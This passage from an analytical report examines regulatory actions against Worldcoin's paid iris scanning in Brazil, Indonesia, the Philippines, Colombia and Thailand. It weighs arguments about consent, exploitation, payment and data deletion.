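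Gisele fits that pattern, because she had a doubt, weighed it and took the money. The resident of Heliópolis may not, but we can't tell from a short interview whether the payment stopped that person from asking questions or nobody offered answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether people in São Paulo understood the risks less well when the payment was larger or their need greater. The ANPD did not have to prove that they did, because a precautionary order requires only a risk of serious harm. Its reasoning supports the order better than it supports the broader claim that hundreds of thousands of people could not think clearly.

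An unfair price is a separate wrong. Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and gain from it, because one may still take unfair advantage of the other. He defined a fair price as roughly what a competitive market would produce. There is no such market for iris codes, and other ways of judging the price give very different results. 600 reais is generous pay for a few minutes, but it comes to only 7.50 reais a year over the 80 years for which the Bavarian regulator thought an 18-year-old's code would need protection.

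A better test would be what Worldcoin earns from each user. Correio da Manhã's *CPI da Íris ouve empresa sobre coleta de dados biométricos* (2026) reports that the company's head of public policy in Brazil told the city inquiry it was not yet making a profit. This could change if banks and other businesses pay to use World ID, and people who sold their tokens immediately would not share in the gain. For now, underpayment is the least supported of the three claims. The company also told the ANPD that it normally offers everyone the same quantity of WLD worldwide, so it does not seem to have set a lower price for poorer people.

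Critics who speak of data colonialism would find this focus on price too narrow, because they object to who sets the terms and who ends up in control. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who developed the idea in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), compare the way companies extract data from human life with the way colonial powers seized land and resources. Sherman (2025) argues in *Paying for Iris Scans* that where companies pay for data, the rich can afford to refuse and the poor end up under more surveillance.

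The location of the shops and the choice of mostly poor countries for the field tests both fit Sherman's argument. But Worldcoin also operates in rich countries, and Couldry and Mejias apply their theory to people there too. Their theory is therefore better at explaining why anyone might object to the project than at showing that it wrongs Brazilians or Kenyans in particular.

### What a ban costs the people it protects

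The best objection to the ANPD's order is that it takes income from poor adults who chose the deal. Débora wanted to invest, and Gisele knew what she was doing. Wertheimer asked more generally how, if a company may refuse to deal with someone, it can be worse to offer them a deal that they accept and that leaves them better off.

The Brazilian order makes the puzzle harder because unpaid scans remained lawful. The company could take the same data from the same woman, at the same risk to her, as long as it didn't pay her. The ANPD's best answer is that an unpaid offer attracts only people who want a World ID for its own sake. The company's decision to stop scanning suggests that few people do. Stopping spared many people the risk, but it also cost them about 600 reais each.

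One reply is that a scan is irreversible, because a worker can leave a bad job but nobody can replace an iris. The ANPD's inspectors cited this when they recommended urgent action. But an unpaid scan is just as permanent, so this argument alone would apply equally to unpaid scans. It supports a ban on payment only if payment draws in people who would otherwise have avoided the risk, as it evidently did. The argument would also be much weaker if users could have their data reliably erased.

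A stronger reply is that people were poorly informed, because the case for letting adults sell something assumes that they know what they are selling. But the natural remedy for that is to inform them. Miola himself welcomed the Portuguese websites and a new mini-app explaining how the company used data. The ANPD could have gone further and required a waiting period between the explanation and the scan, with payment allowed afterwards.

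The token's changing price weakens the objection in another way. People in São Paulo agreed to be paid over a year in a token with no fixed value. If WLD halved in price, a monthly instalment worth 40 reais would be worth 20. After the February ruling, some users could not withdraw money or check their balance, and the company said that they had not used the app correctly. So the income that the ban took away was less certain than "600 reais" suggests. Requiring payment in reais on the day of the scan would again be a milder remedy than a ban.

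It is easier to justify a pause while the ANPD investigates than a permanent ban on the basis of these replies. The ANPD ordered a pause, but it has now lasted well over a year, and the longer it lasts, the closer it comes to a permanent ban for someone who wanted the money.

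## Indonesia's suspension and the orders of other governments

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, Komdigi, suspended Worldcoin on 4 May 2025, a day before the Kenyan High Court ordered the project's scans erased. The ministry cited a problem with registration, and six weeks later it also faulted the company's handling of data. Between September and November 2025, regulators in the Philippines, Colombia and Thailand went further and ruled that users' consent was invalid.

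### The suspension of May 2025

Indonesia has required technology companies to register as electronic system operators since 2020. A registered company gets a certificate, and one that fails to register risks warnings, fines and finally a block by internet providers, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance*. When Komdigi suspends a certificate, the company loses legal permission to run the service. The suspension does not determine what happens to data the service has already collected.

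Komdigi acted on complaints from the public. Long queues had formed in Bekasi and Depok, two cities on the edge of Jakarta, and The Jakarta Post (2025) described crowds of young and elderly people, including online taxi drivers and stay-at-home mothers. Reported payments ranged from 100,000 to 800,000 rupiah ($6 to $48). The monthly minimum wage in both cities was between 5.1 and 5.7 million rupiah, so the largest payment was about 15% of it, compared with 40% or more in São Paulo and Nairobi.

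The ministry's preliminary inquiry found that one of the project's local operators, PT Terang Bulan Abadi, had no registration. Worldcoin was using a certificate that belonged to another company, PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara. ANTARA (2025) reported that Alexander Sabar, the director general for digital supervision, called this a serious violation of regulations from 2019 and 2021 that make online services accountable to the public. The ministry suspended the certificate and summoned both companies.

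Because of the mismatch, anyone with a complaint who looked up the certificate could have contacted the wrong company.

Tools for Humanity said a day later that it had paused voluntarily, a word it had also used in Brazil, while it waited for clarity about licensing. It hoped to continue a "constructive and supportive dialogue" with government agencies, according to *Academic Warns of 'Data Colonialism' Risk Behind Worldcoin's Retina Scans* (Dhanya, 2025).

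### What Komdigi found afterwards

Tools for Humanity told the ministry that it had collected iris data from more than 500,000 people in Indonesia since 2021. Six local operators carried out the scans. Biometric Update's *Regulator presses TFH for details on World biometric data collection in Indonesia* reports that the business registered only in 2025, so it had scanned people for about four years without registration. The "social assistance giveaway" in the village of Gunungguruh took place during that period.

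The company repeated that outside institutions hold only anonymous numbers. It also said the Orb sends the encrypted image and iris code to the user's phone and then deletes its own copies, according to VOI's *Tools For Humanity Affirms World Doesn't Save Any User Data*.

On 16 June 2025 Komdigi announced that the suspension would remain in place. Its technical audit had found that Tools for Humanity and PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara did not fully comply with Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law, and that Tools for Humanity had not met the basic duties of a registered operator. Sabar said the ministry had also received reports of the company targeting vulnerable groups, including children, the elderly, disabled people and residents of remote areas, according to Investortrust's *Sanctions Remain, Indonesia Blocks World App Over Ongoing Privacy Breaches* (2025).

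The ministry imposed four obligations, which Raidi (2025), in *Indonesia Suspends World ID Platform, Demand Deletion of Indonesian Iris Data*, lists. The companies had to:

- stop collecting and processing iris data, including hashed (scrambled) data from earlier scans
- permanently delete the iris codes and other encrypted biometric data of Indonesian users stored on their devices
- reform their data governance and security, and guarantee that they would process no children's data
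- comply fully with Indonesian regulations before resuming

The deletion order, as Raidi words it, covers the copies that users control on their phones. It is unclear whether it also covers the shares of iris codes that outside institutions hold. The order to stop processing could matter more. If "hashed data" includes the shares, the company would have to remove half a million Indonesians from the comparison it runs at every sign-up, and any of them could then sign up again in another country as a new person.

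Komdigi is not known to have ruled on whether those people validly consented by tapping through the agreement, and Indonesia has no dedicated data protection authority they could ask instead. Komdigi had questioned the company about financial incentives in May, but none of its four obligations forbids payment, although Brazil's order does. Worldcoin could therefore meet all four and return with the same offer of tokens.

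The suspension seems to have lasted at least several months, since *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (Smalley, 2025) still listed Indonesia among the countries with a ban in November 2025. It is unclear whether the company deleted the data or has applied to resume.

### Critics of the registration rules

Indonesia has used the same rules against Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Alia Yofira, a researcher at the technology and human rights group Purplecode, told Global Voices that the government blocked a Wikimedia system because the organisation refused to register. She argues that blocking websites can violate human rights because it cuts people off from information. The government says registration limits harmful content and protects personal data. Yofira also says that Komdigi met privately with platforms after large demonstrations in August 2025, and that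 TikTok and Instagram then restricted live video. TikTok called its decision voluntary, and the government denied giving a direct order.

Komdigi may still have been right about Worldcoin. The project had used another company's certificate, and after the suspension the ministry audited how Worldcoin handled data. But a missing registration is weak evidence that a service is dangerous. It exposed an encyclopedia's publisher and an iris-scanning business to the same sanction, and a ministry could also use it as grounds to remove a service it opposed for other reasons.

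Registration also did little to protect people beforehand. Worldcoin scanned people in Indonesia for years without registering, and the ministry intervened only when the queues became conspicuous. In Kenya the companies did register, and the scans went ahead under certificates that a judge later criticised. Registration does help a government act quickly. Komdigi could stop the scans after a simple check of company names, whereas its review of the data took another six weeks.

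### The Philippines, Colombia and Thailand

The Philippine order is closest to Brazil's in its reasoning, but its remedy is much broader. On 23 September 2025 the National Privacy Commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop all scanning, remove World App from the country's app stores and stop transferring data it had already collected. The commission acted under the Data Privacy Act of 2012, using a procedure that lets it issue an order without first hearing the other side, as BitPinas' *NPC Commissioner Shares Cease-and-Desist Order vs. Tools for Humanity* (2025) explains.

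The commission found that the tokens created "undue financial pressure". Unlike the Kenyan judge, it cited sworn statements from people who had signed up, including one person whose only reason for doing so was "the promise that I would get money or an incentive". That statement proves the money changed the person's decision, but not that they misjudged the risk. The commission's finding that consent was uninformed has firmer support. According to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, users received a 29-page technical privacy notice immediately before the scan. The commission also found no mechanism to ensure the company deleted biometric data when someone withdrew consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by Global Identity Platform*.

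Its argument about proportionality is weaker. The commission considered iris scans excessive because less intrusive methods were available, and it suggested that a person's physical presence at registration could show that they were not a bot. But a clerk who sees a visitor can't tell whether the same person signed up last week at another of the 31 sites. Identity documents would catch many repeat sign-ups, but they would make users somewhat less anonymous.

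The commission also noticed that one consent form allowed the company to keep image data for up to ten years, while the company said publicly that it deleted images within seconds. Both could be true if the form concerned the optional storage that Worldcoin has offered elsewhere, but a user at an Orb would have had to work that out from the documents.

The company called the order a "surprising reversal" after a year of consultation and a change in the commission's leadership. Context.ph's *Altman-backed program appeals NPC ban on identity project* reports that the company said it had enrolled millions of Filipinos since launching in the Philippines in February 2025, and that it announced a motion for reconsideration. If the figure is right, the country supplied a large share of the roughly 18 million people registered worldwide. The outcome of the motion is unclear. The government was divided,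 as BitPinas reports that the Department of Information and Communications Technology, whose sandbox the project had joined, intervened on the company's side.

Colombia's order is the most final. On 3 October 2025, its data protection regulator, the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, ordered the "immediate and definitive closure" of the project's data processing and the deletion of all sensitive data, including iris codes. The project had scanned thousands of people there since the first half of 2024. The companies appealed, and the regulator upheld the order in full on 18 June 2026. According to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*, they cannot appeal further within the administrative process, though this does not rule out a court case.

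The regulator found several breaches of Colombia's data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012. The companies lacked compliant policies, adequate security and a procedure for handling people's questions about their data, and they had not obtained valid consent. In the regulator's view, consent to biometric processing "cannot be conditioned on economic incentives that affect a person's will" (quoted in Moss, 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*). Taken literally, this rules out any payment that persuades people to consent.

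Colombia's regulator also held that encrypting or fragmenting biometric data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. The Bavarian authority reached the same conclusion in 2024, but its decision was still under appeal when last reported. The Colombian ruling now stands, and the companies cannot avoid the deletion order by splitting the iris codes into shares.

On 24 November 2025, Thailand's Personal Data Protection Committee ordered a halt to the project and the deletion of data from 1.2 million people, more than twice Indonesia's total. It found that the project had not obtained sufficient consent under the Personal Data Protection Act. According to Biometric Update, the Thai operator paused its scans and planned to challenge the decision in court. No court ruling is known.

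Thailand is also the only one of the three known to have opened a criminal investigation. On 8 January 2026, six weeks after the deletion order, officers searched five sites in Bangkok and seized four Orbs. They wanted to find out whether the devices held the data of the 1.2 million people and where else it had gone, according to the Department of Special Investigation's *DSI launches operation to search 5 locations* (2026).

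At the end of January, the investigators reported that most participants had come for the tokens and had misunderstood or not known about the legally required consent. They also linked the companies behind the project to an agreement between Thailand's digital economy ministry and a foreign investment fund, according to the Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026). Tools for Humanity had already hired a law firm to examine whether its Thai business broke the US law against bribing foreign officials. The company said that it knew of no facts establishing a violation and that it had cut ties with the partner concerned, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity hired two law firms to probe bribery*.

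### How far this was a Global South response

Richer places acted earlier than most of these countries, though later than Kenya. In early 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin to suspend its activities, and Portugal's followed within weeks, in March, out of concern for minors. That May, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered an end to the scans after finding that they broke privacy law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia suspends eye-scanning Worldcoin crypto project* (2025). Not every government in the Global South stopped the project. Argentina opened an inquiry, and Fortune (2025) was still listing it as an investigation in June 2025, separately from the bans in Spain and Hong Kong. When Worldcoin launched in Ecuador, the central bank said only that cryptocurrency was not legal tender, according to PYMNTS. It is unclear what either country did later.

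The emphasis on payment is more likely to be distinctive. It was central to the decisions in Kenya, Brazil, the Philippines and Colombia, and the Thai authorities also raised it. Regulators in these countries had seen large crowds come for the money. Biometric Update's *Philippines privacy authority orders halt to World biometrics processing* quotes a statement by the Philippine deputy commissioner, Jose Amelito Belarmino, about practices that "exploit socioeconomic vulnerabilities". But the objection rests on the rule that consent must be free, which is also part of European law. Indonesia based its suspension on other grounds, although the payments drew similar crowds there.

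In June 2026 Tools for Humanity announced that it would focus on security products for businesses and reduce its presence in most of its markets. Biometric Update reports that it also plans to adapt the Orb for self-service use. The bans had shut the company out of several countries where it had signed up many people, but it was also trying to move away from cryptocurrency, so it is unclear how much the bans contributed to the retreat.
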